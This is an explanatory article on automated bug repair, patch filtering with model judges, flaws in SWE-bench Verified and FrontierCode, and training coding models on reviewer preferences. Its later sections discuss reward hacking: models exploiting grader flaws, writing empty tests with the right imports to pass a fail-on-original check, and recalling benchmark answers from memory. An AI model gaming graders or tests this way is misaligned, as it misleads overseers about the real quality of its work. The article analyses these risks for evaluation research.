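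In *Abstain and Validate* (2026), Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues added a filter before Passerine's repair attempt and another after it. They call the first abstention. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small model, reads the bug's title and description, a list of the agent's tools, and five guidelines. The guidelines cover, for example, whether the report points to the faulty code and whether a small, local fix seems likely. The model must answer "success" or "failure", and the bug's score is the probability the model gives to "success". Passerine skips the bug if the score is below 0.5.

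The model can't look at the code, so it depends heavily on how well someone wrote the report. Accepted reports averaged 1,239 characters and 5.3 names that looked like code, compared with 772 characters and 3.0 names for the rest. An easy bug with a short report may never get a repair attempt.

Abstention discards many fixable bugs. Passerine solved 47 of the 174 human-reported bugs in the study at least once in 20 attempts. The published rates imply that abstention kept only about 17 of those 47, along with 21 of the 127 that Passerine never solved.

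A prediction about the bug also cannot help to choose between two patches for it. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) illustrates this with a toy model in which each attempt succeeds at random, with odds that depend only on the issue and the model attempting it. A score based only on how hard each issue is ranks a successful attempt above a failed one 90% of the time across all issues, but does no better than chance when both attempts are at the same issue.

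### Judging a patch without the answer

After the repair attempt, Cambronero and colleagues' second filter works as follows:

1. Software builds the patched code and runs the tests that directly depend on the changed files. It drops patches that fail, as well as those where the agent's own last test run failed.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the bug report and the original version of the files the agent edited. It writes a fix specification, which usually contains a diagnosis and a list of properties that a correct fix should have. It has not seen the reference patch.
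3. In a separate call, the same model reads the report, the specification, the agent's patch and any test results. It decides whether the patch fixes the bug and explains why.
4. Software calculates a confidence score. The score is zero if the model decided that the bug was not fixed. Otherwise it is based on the probability *p* that the model gave to each of the *T* tokens in its answer:

confidence = exp[(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_T) / *T*]

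This is the geometric mean of the probabilities. An answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 would score √0.36, or 0.6.

A team can accept every patch that the model classifies as fixed, or only those with the highest scores. A cutoff at the 75th percentile keeps roughly the top quarter of all patches left after step 1, and a cutoff at the 90th keeps the top tenth. Percentile cutoffs suit a team with a fixed amount of reviewing time, but they require a batch of patches to compare, and they keep some patches even if the whole batch is bad.

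The specification made the model's yes-or-no verdict more useful. After step 1, 19% of the patches would pass the hidden test. Among the patches the model accepted with a specification, 30% would pass. Without one, the model accepted nearly every patch, so only 20% of those it accepted would pass.

A specification can also be wrong. To resolve one bug report, the agent needed to remove decimals from amounts in a particular case, but it changed a setting that removed them everywhere. The specification named the right function but left out the restriction to that case, so the model accepted the patch with high confidence.

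### From 174 bugs to 12

Cambronero and colleagues measure the result with a filtered success rate. Take only the bugs that still have at least one patch after filtering, pick *k* of the surviving patches for each bug at random, and ask how often at least one of them succeeds. In symbols:

filtered success@*k* = average over remaining bugs of [1 − C(*n*′ − *c*′, *k*) / C(*n*′, *k*)]

Here *n*′ is the number of patches left for a bug, *c*′ is how many of them succeed, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If five patches are left and two of them succeed, the rate is 1 − 3/5, or 40%, for one pick and 1 − 3/10, or 70%, for two picks.

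When filtering removes every patch for a bug, that bug drops out of the average, so the success rate can rise while the tool fixes fewer bugs. The last column of this table shows the effect. It is the number of bugs multiplied by the success rate for one pick, which is the expected number of fixes if a reviewer sees one random patch per bug.

| Filter | Bugs left | Success rate | Expected fixes |
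|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% | 20 |
| Abstention | 39 | 21% | 8 |
| Abstention, then the model's yes-or-no verdict | 33 | 29% | 10 |
| Abstention, then the 75th-percentile cutoff | 25 | 35% | 9 |
| Abstention, then the 90th-percentile cutoff | 12 | 53% | 6 |

Abstention accounts for most of the lost fixes. Reviewing the patches afterwards loses few, and at first adds some. The agent made 20 attempts at each bug, so throwing out bad attempts makes a random pick from the rest more likely to work.

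The rise from 11% to 53% somewhat overstates the benefit of the model-based filters, because the 11% includes attempts that didn't build or broke existing tests, which no team would send to a reviewer. Filtering by builds and tests alone raised the rate to 14%. The 53% is also based on just 12 bugs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 25% and 80%.

A tool that makes only one attempt per bug would lose far more. Cambronero and colleagues calculated the chance that the patch filter, without abstention, would let through a patch that passes the hidden test. The chance was 0.54 with the yes-or-no verdict, 0.36 with the 75th-percentile cutoff and 0.16 with the 90th, the strictest setting, which would hide about five in six working patches from developers.

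### Passing the hidden test or pleasing a person

All the figures for the 174 bugs measure success by a hidden test, so they don't show whether anyone would merge the patches. In Rondon's earlier sample of human-reported bugs, about three in ten bugs with a passing patch had no correct patch. Cambronero and colleagues used human judgment for two other sets of bugs.

One set contained 198 null-pointer bugs, which crash a program when it tries to use an object that doesn't exist. Code owners had judged some of the patches during live use, and the researchers judged the rest. Of the patches that built and passed tests, 38% were acceptable. Filtering by the yes-or-no verdict barely raised that share, but the 75th-percentile cutoff raised it to 46% and the 90th-percentile cutoff to 62%. This is the best evidence that such a filter can select patches that people will accept, though nearly four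 in ten of those left after the 90th-percentile cutoff were still unacceptable.

The other set contained 50 bugs found by sanitizers. For these, the researchers checked whether each patch did the same thing as the reference patch. Half of the patches that passed the reproducing test did, and the strictest cutoff raised the share to 62%. But the filter did not help with the two most common kinds of bug, which made up 30 of the 50.

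One of those kinds was the data race, in which two threads of a program use the same data at once and at least one changes it. Requiring a patch to pass the reproducing test roughly tripled the acceptance rate for data races, but adding the model's review lowered it slightly at every setting. Cambronero and colleagues suggest that locks may be the reason. A lock makes other threads wait while one uses the data, which ends the race, so the patch passes both the test and the model's review. But if the lock covers more code than necessary, threads wait needlessly and the program slows down, so a Google developer might reject the patch. This explanation is a hypothesis, but it fits the wider pattern that checking only whether a patch fixes the bug lets through patches that reviewers do not want.

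### Asking for a test with the fix

Code owners at Google told the Passerine team that they strongly prefer a fix to come with a test that reproduces the bug. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (Cheng, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a test gives the owners more confidence in the fix and helps it meet internal coding standards. The test also stays in the codebase, where it can catch the bug if it returns. In a count made with a language model, 39% of the fixes that people at Google wrote for null-pointer bugs in 2024 added or changed a test.

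Many repair systems write a test that reproduces the bug, use it to check their fix, and then discard it. Cheng and colleagues instead told Passerine to deliver the fix and the test in one patch. They compared three versions of this instruction (test first, fix first, or in any order) with agents that wrote only a fix or only a test. Each agent had 20 attempts at each of 120 human-reported bugs.

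Writing a fix and a test together did not reduce the number of bugs fixed. The agent that could choose which to write first fixed eight bugs that the fix-only agent missed, and missed four that the fix-only agent fixed. Nearly all of these bugs were fixed in only one of 20 attempts, so luck could explain the difference. The agents that wrote both also produced valid tests for about as many bugs as the test-only agent, so Google can maintain one system instead of two.

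The tests were a good filter. Of all the patches from the any-order agent, 18% passed the hidden test. Among patches whose own test failed on the buggy code and passed on the fixed code, 44% passed the hidden test. Having a language model check that the test failed for the right reason raised this only to 45%.

Google's existing method for choosing a patch worked against tests, however. It grouped identical patches, picked one from the largest group, and settled ties in favour of the shortest. Test code varies more than fixes do, so patches with tests ended up in small groups, and they were also longer. Cheng and colleagues tried other rules:

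| Selection rule | Fixable bugs for which it picked a working fix | Picked patches with both a working fix and a valid test |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rule | 81% | 8% |
| Group by the fix alone, then prefer patches with a test | 76% | 16% |
| Reject every patch without a test | 54% | 24% |

They recommend the middle rule because requiring a test excludes too many good fixes, often because the agent wrote a test and then deleted it, believing it was only a temporary aid. Clearer instructions might prevent these deletions.

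A patch can pass a test written by the same agent and still be wrong, because the agent may have based both on the same misunderstanding of the bug. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which 22% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches that passed model-written tests failed the hidden evaluation. The failure rate rose to 25% when the model kept revising its patches to satisfy those tests. They also cite a filter based on generated tests, in which 48% of the accepted patches passed the benchmark's own tests, but the filter discarded four-fifths of the patches that would have passed.

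Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether adding tests led code owners to merge more patches. Engineers on Google's XLA compiler, which prepares machine-learning programs for Google's chips, think adding tests makes review much faster. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) says that a small patch with a minimal failing test lets an expert confirm within seconds that the bug is real. The engineers therefore limit the length of their agents' patches, even when a broader rewrite might be better in the end.

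### One patch or several?

A reviewer is sometimes more likely to get an acceptable patch from several unfiltered patches than from one carefully chosen patch. For the sanitizer bugs, a single patch chosen with the strictest cutoff had a 62% chance of being acceptable. Four random patches that had passed only the reproducing test had a 74% chance of including at least one acceptable patch. An imperfect judge helps little when a good test has already removed most of the bad patches.

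Showing the reviewer several patches also gives them a choice. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) notes that an engineer may want to compare valid repairs that change different parts of the code. A reviewer who saw all four patches to `fetch_name` would pick the bare guard at once, without having to explain what is wrong with the others. A majority vote might have picked the old-library patch if most attempts had used `oldhttp`. *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (2026) observes that the correct fix is usually among the candidates but is easy to miss when software selects one.

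Patches take time to read. In *Program Repair* (2022), people took an average of 7.3 minutes to recognise a correct patch and 10.3 minutes to recognise an incorrect one. Wrong patches also made them worse at fixing the bug. *Interactive Patch Filtering as Debugging Aid* (2020) reduced that harm with a tool that asks the developer questions about the bug and uses the answers to rule out patches. With it, developers repaired 62.5% more bugs and spent 25.3% less time debugging, and they did not do significantly worse even when every patch was wrong.

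Grouping patches by what they do can also reduce how much reviewers have to read. *Test-based Patch Clustering for Automatically-Generated Patches Assessment* (2022) generated tests to find patches that behave alike. For 38% of bugs, every group contained only correct patches or only incorrect ones, so a reviewer could read one patch from each group. This wouldn't help with style, because the bare guard and the reformatting patch behave identically and would be in the same group.

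Patches can take up reviewers' time even when reviewers don't need to act on them. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta of a tool that suggests patches in response to review comments. When reviewers could see the suggestions, they spent 6.7% longer looking at each change. The suggestions were meant for the author of the change, so Meta collapsed them in the reviewer's view, and a second trial found no significant slowdown.

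### Reviewer time against lost fixes

Whether a patch is worth showing depends on how likely it is to be good and how much work a good one saves. Suppose a good fix saves an hour. Given the reading times above, showing a good patch saves a net of about 52.7 minutes, and showing a bad one wastes about 10.3. The patch is worth showing if its chance of being good exceeds 10.3 / (10.3 + 52.7), or about 16%.

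With these numbers, showing one random attempt for each of the 174 bugs would lose about nine hours overall. Abstention alone would gain two hours, and each of the three combined settings would gain between four and five. But if a good fix saves three hours, showing an attempt for every bug would gain 30 hours, and the best filtered setting would gain only 24. A team might therefore use a strict filter on patches for small bugs and a looser one on patches for bugs that would take a person half a day.

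This estimate counts every patch that passes the hidden test as good, and it leaves out the harm done when a reviewer merges a bad patch. It also leaves out the effect of bad patches on reviewers' trust. Cano and colleagues warn that even 5% false alarms is enough to make engineers ignore automated bug reports. Reviewers may lose patience with bad patches in the same way, so the XLA team ranks fixes by severity and sends them only to reviewers who have opted in.

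A filter's record at rejecting bad patches does not reliably predict how useful it is. Wu and colleagues describe two evaluations of PATCH-SIM, a filter that compares how a program runs before and after a patch. In the original evaluation, it rejected 62 of 110 incorrect patches and none of 29 correct ones. In a later test across ten repair tools, it cut the number of cases in which the top-ranked patch was correct from 176 to 127. Another filter, PRISM, raised that number to 185 and left people fewer patches to inspect.

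In daily use, nobody reads the patches a filter rejects, so the team doesn't know how many good fixes it is losing. A reviewer could estimate this by reading a small random sample of the rejected patches.

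## How can benchmarks and training reward acceptable patches?

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 tasks from which METR drew its sample, became a standard way to compare coding models. A company can raise its score by training models to pass tests, but not by making their patches easier to review. Newer benchmarks try to score patches by what a maintainer would think of them, and models could be trained to improve on a similar score.

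### Wrong patches that pass

SWE-bench Verified gives the model a bug report and the project's code from before the fix, but not the tests. The grading software applies the model's patch, adds the tests from the human fix, and runs only the test files that the human fix changed. The patch counts as correct if they all pass.

A patch can pass a benchmark's tests and still break something that another test file covers. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's tests on 877 passing patches from three repair tools. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed a test that the reference patch passed.

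To find faults that no existing test covered, they built PatchDiff, which looks for differences in behaviour between a patch and the reference patch:

1. Software runs the project's tests on both versions and records the calls that lead to the changed code. It picks up to ten functions, preferring those closest to the change.
2. GPT-4o mini reads both patches and writes tests that should pass with one and fail with the other.
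3. If a test fails with both patches, the model gets up to two chances to repair it.
4. Software runs each remaining test 20 times per patch. It keeps the test only if it always passes with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

SymPy, a mathematics library, had a bug that made it reject ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates when users turned automatic evaluation off. An agent's patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. SymPy then accepted ordinary points, but it also accepted points with imaginary coordinates, which it should reject. PatchDiff exposed the fault with a test that created such a point.

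PatchDiff found that 29.6% of the passing patches differed from the reference, but a patch can differ and still be right. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of these patches and judged 22 wrong and four correct. They could not decide about the other 51, mostly because the bug report did not specify what the program should do. They estimate that 11% of all passing patches were wrong and that this inflated the tools' scores by 6.4 percentage points (6.2 in the paper's abstract). The 11% counts only clear errors, and if the undecided patches were all wrong too, the same calculation would give about 31%. An earlier study, *SWE-Bench+* (2024), found that 12.5% of one GPT-4 agent's passing patches on this benchmark were incorrect and another 9.8% were incomplete.

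Unrequested edits, which had no counterpart in the reference patch, accounted for eight of the 22 wrong patches. Among all the inspected patches, such edits caused the difference from the reference in 27%, while omissions caused it in 5%. One patch fixed a bug in Django but also repeated a neighbouring line, which put duplicate entries in a list. A reviewer who objects to unrequested edits will therefore sometimes catch a bug.

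### Right patches that fail

The tests also reject good patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks (27.6%). OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct fix didn't need. One task asked for a change to pylint, a Python linter, and its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentioned that name, so a working patch that called the function something else would fail.
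- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description didn't ask for. One human fix in SymPy had resolved three separate problems. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

OpenAI found serious problems in 82 of the tasks it audited, or 59.4%. It deliberately chose difficult tasks, so that rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%.

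Some models may have passed flawed tests from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not spell out, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from Django's release notes in its written reasoning. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some tasks or their human-written fixes. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended another test-based benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, until better benchmarks exist. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

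Adding tests to a benchmark can catch more wrong patches, but it can also cause the benchmark to reject acceptable ones. Projects such as UTBoost add tests to catch wrong patches, and PatchDiff's tests could be used the same way. However, PatchDiff uses the reference patch as the standard, so a benchmark that adopted all of its tests would also reject the 51 undecided patches, some of which may reflect a different but reasonable choice. Wang and colleagues suggest adding only the tests that exposed a confirmed fault.

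### Checking more than behaviour

When a program already does the right thing, better tests of its behavior can't resolve complaints about legacy libraries, style or scope. Software can check some of these complaints in other ways. For example, some projects have tests that inspect the source code for problems such as stray spaces at the ends of lines. Wang and colleagues excluded patches that failed only such tests because they were studying correctness, but a benchmark for acceptable patches should count those failures.

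FrontierCode, which Cognition launched in June 2026, combines automatic checks with a model judge. The table applies its methods to the four `fetch_name` patches.

| What FrontierCode checks | How | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Runs hidden tests | None of the four patches |
| Build, lint and existing features | Runs the project's own commands | The old-library patch, if the linter bans `oldhttp` |
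| The agent's own tests | Runs them on the original code, where they must fail | A patch whose new test would have passed anyway |
| Scope | Limits the files and lines a patch may change, and can have a model check where the edits fall | The reformatting patch, and perhaps the timeout patch |
| Code quality | Has a model compare the patch with a written requirement | The old-library patch, if the requirement mentions the move to `http` |

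For open-ended tasks, FrontierCode can also have a language model adapt the tests or the program so they fit together. A working pylint patch with a different function name could then pass. But the model might also hide a real fault in the process.

### Who decides what is mergeable

For the first version of FrontierCode, more than 20 open-source maintainers built 150 tasks from 36 projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The agent receives a description about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, along with the project's guidelines on tests, linting and style. The maintainer divides the grading criteria into blockers, which would stop a merge, and non-blockers, which affect only the score. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

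The average score is therefore not a merge rate. Suppose an agent makes five attempts. Three clear every blocker and score 90%, 80% and 70%, and the other two score zero. The average score is 48%, but the pass rate is 60%. A patch that scores zero can also be nearly ready, so an estimate of the remaining work, like the one METR made in its pilot, is more useful to someone deciding whether to use an agent.

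Lu and colleagues give an example of how strict the blockers can be. The task was to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in a C++ project. Simplified, the maintainer wanted the first version below, and Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the second:

```cpp
// what the maintainer wanted
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";

// what Claude Opus 4.8 wrote
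LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so no test of the output would distinguish them. But if the project later sent its warnings to a file, only half of this message would go there with the second version. The objection is reasonable, though another maintainer might merge the patch and mention the problem in a comment.

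To check a rubric, the task's author writes four solutions that should earn different scores from 0 to 100%. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher then review the task. Based on an analysis of agents' attempts, Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than on SWE-bench Pro, but they describe this as a reduction in false positives in one place and in all misclassifications in another. They also don't report a blind check of whether maintainers would reach the same verdicts as the grader. Such a check matters because the maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had merged.

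### FrontierCode 2.0

The second version of FrontierCode uses larger tasks and has 43% more blockers. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that the reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. In 80% of tasks, up from 60% in the first version, the reference solution differs from the fix that the project merged, often because reviewers had found cases that the merged fix didn't handle. One of Cognition's auditing agents also found a security hole in a project's own code.

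Many of the criteria concern thoroughness, meaning requirements that an agent could infer from the task and the codebase. For example, if the description mentions a bug in one function and a sibling function has the same bug, the agent should fix both. The smallest possible patch can therefore fail these criteria, and a scope limit based on a narrow fix would penalize patches that meet them.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 |
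|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

The two leading models lost about ten points on the new version, while the others lost 19 to 27. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the highest of the models it compared. The pass rate can't be lower than the score, so Fable must have cleared every blocker in at least 49.1% of its attempts.

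Cognition has a commercial interest in these results because it sells Devin, a coding agent, and, according to its *Research* page, trains its own models for software engineering. SWE-2, apparently the successor to its SWE-1.6, ranked third of these eight models on version 1.1 but sixth on 2.0, so the new version doesn't obviously favour the company. But Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models from training on them, which also prevents outsiders from checking the rubrics. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page takes its scores from Cognition, so it isn't an independent replication. The page also notes that models ran in different agent frameworks, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, so a difference in score may not come from the model alone.

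### What test rewards leave out

In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, software scores them, and training makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the `fetch_name` bug. Four fail the tests, and the other four are the bare guard, the old-library patch, the reformatting patch and the timeout patch. If passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, the average is 0.5 and all four passing patches beat it by the same amount, so training reinforces the sixty-line patch as strongly as the two-line one. Once every attempt passes, none beats the average, and the test scores no longer change the model.

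Training models only on correctness can also make their patches less acceptable to reviewers. When Ke and colleagues trained models this way, the models learned to fix more bugs but made larger edits.

A rubric can give passing patches different scores, but its weights have to be right. Under the eight-point rubric imagined earlier for this bug, the bare guard scores 1 and the old-library and timeout patches each score 0.75. The reformatting patch loses only the point for renaming, so it scores 0.875. That is above the four patches' average of 0.84, so training on them would make the reformatting patch more likely.

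Treating all the criteria as blockers, as FrontierCode might, would solve this problem because only the bare guard would score above zero. But on a harder task, every attempt might fail at least one blocker and score zero, and the model would then learn nothing from the attempts. A sensible compromise is to start with partial credit and add blockers as the model improves.

### Training towards reviewers' preferences

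When OpenAI introduced its Codex agent in May 2025, it said that it had trained the underlying model, codex-1, to write code that closely matches human style and pull-request preferences. The statement doesn't show how much this training helped. Codex's high merge rate on GitHub that year fits OpenAI's account, but differences in how people used Codex and other agents could also explain it.

The clearest measured gains are for the narrower goal of keeping edits small. Ke and colleagues used a size penalty to achieve this with no loss of correctness. Extending this approach to conventions, library choices and design requires a score for each.

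Maintainers can't write enough rubrics by hand for large-scale training. At FrontierCode's 40 hours per task, 10,000 training tasks would take 400,000 hours. At the rates Gerek and colleagues reported, generating 10,000 rubrics by machine and judging 100 attempts at each task would cost about $7,500.

The quality of those rubrics is a bigger obstacle than their cost. Nearly half of the failed criteria that Raghavendra and colleagues examined were not useful. Random mistakes may partly cancel out over thousands of tasks, but if the rubrics regularly require a fix to go where the human put it, the model will learn that rule.

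A team could instead train a learned reviewer on past decisions. It shows a model pairs of patches, one of which reviewers preferred, and trains it to give each patch a score *s*. A standard formula turns the scores into a prediction:

probability that reviewers prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B))

If patch A scores one point higher than patch B, the predicted probability that A is preferred is 73%. The scores can then serve as rewards for the model that writes patches. This approach could capture preferences that nobody has written down, which may be why Spangher and colleagues predicted decisions better when they also learned from past decisions.

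Merge records are a poor source of training pairs. Maintainers merge documentation more often than bug fixes, and they close some good patches because a colleague has already fixed the same problem. A model trained on these records could learn to favour the kinds of changes that are merged most often. Having a reviewer read and compare two patches for the same bug would avoid most of these problems, but it takes more of the reviewer's time.

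### Pleasing the grader

Training reinforces whatever earns a high score, including patches that the grader scores highly by mistake. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that scoring software has to measure what evaluators intend and be hard for models to game.

The judge that Shi and colleagues tested at Google accepted 63 of 115 patches, and human raters considered 41 of those 63 valid. Suppose training made a model write only the kinds of patch that this judge accepts, in the same proportions. The judge's acceptance rate would rise from 55% to 100%, but the share of valid patches would rise only from 38% to 65%. The patches would improve, but the judge's score would exaggerate the improvement. If the model then learned to write more of the invalid patches that the judge accepts, the score would stay at 100% while quality fell.

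Automatic checks have loopholes too. FrontierCode requires an agent's new tests to fail on the original code. But a test that imports a function the patch adds will fail there whatever it checks, because the function doesn't exist yet. An agent trained on this criterion alone could learn to write empty tests with the right imports. Cognition has task authors and Devin look for such loopholes before it accepts a rubric, but no search will find them all.

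A developer can limit the damage from a flawed grader by training with one grader and measuring progress with another, and by having maintainers regularly judge a blind sample of patches. If the training score keeps rising while the maintainers' acceptance rate stays flat, the model is probably learning to exploit those flaws.

### Will reviewers' tastes matter less?

This effort may address a temporary problem. If agents take over maintenance, fewer people will read the code, and whether a variable is called `body` or `payload` may make no difference to an agent. Some unwelcome changes could also become easy to undo. If an agent could replace every use of `oldhttp` in an afternoon, one more call would hardly matter.

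Human review is already declining in some places. The firm that He and colleagues studied relaxed some of its scrutiny without immediate trouble, but its experience doesn't show whether the code is getting harder to change, which is what maintainers worry about.

Cognition draws the opposite conclusion from agents' growing independence, arguing that an agent has to work out people's unstated preferences itself if they want to hand over a task without repeatedly correcting it. Cognition sells an agent meant to do this, but the argument applies to any team that is still responsible for its software.

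Many of these preferences also matter for reasons other than readability. The timeout patch would make users wait a minute no matter who maintains the code. An agent that later redirected the C++ project's warnings would have to find the stray `std::cerr` lines, just as a person would. Agents may also make drift worse by copying it. In the experiment on deprecated functions, models were far more likely to produce an outdated call when the surrounding code was outdated. Those were older models completing single lines, so an agent that can search a whole project may do better.

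Researchers could test much of this by giving agents the same series of later tasks in two versions of a project that behave identically, one that follows the project's conventions and one that has drifted from them. If the agents did equally well at the same cost, the only reason left to enforce those conventions would be to help human readers. Naming and layout seem likely to lose importance first, because software can translate or reformat them on demand. Limits on what a patch may change seem likely to last longest, because they concern what the program does and who agreed to it.
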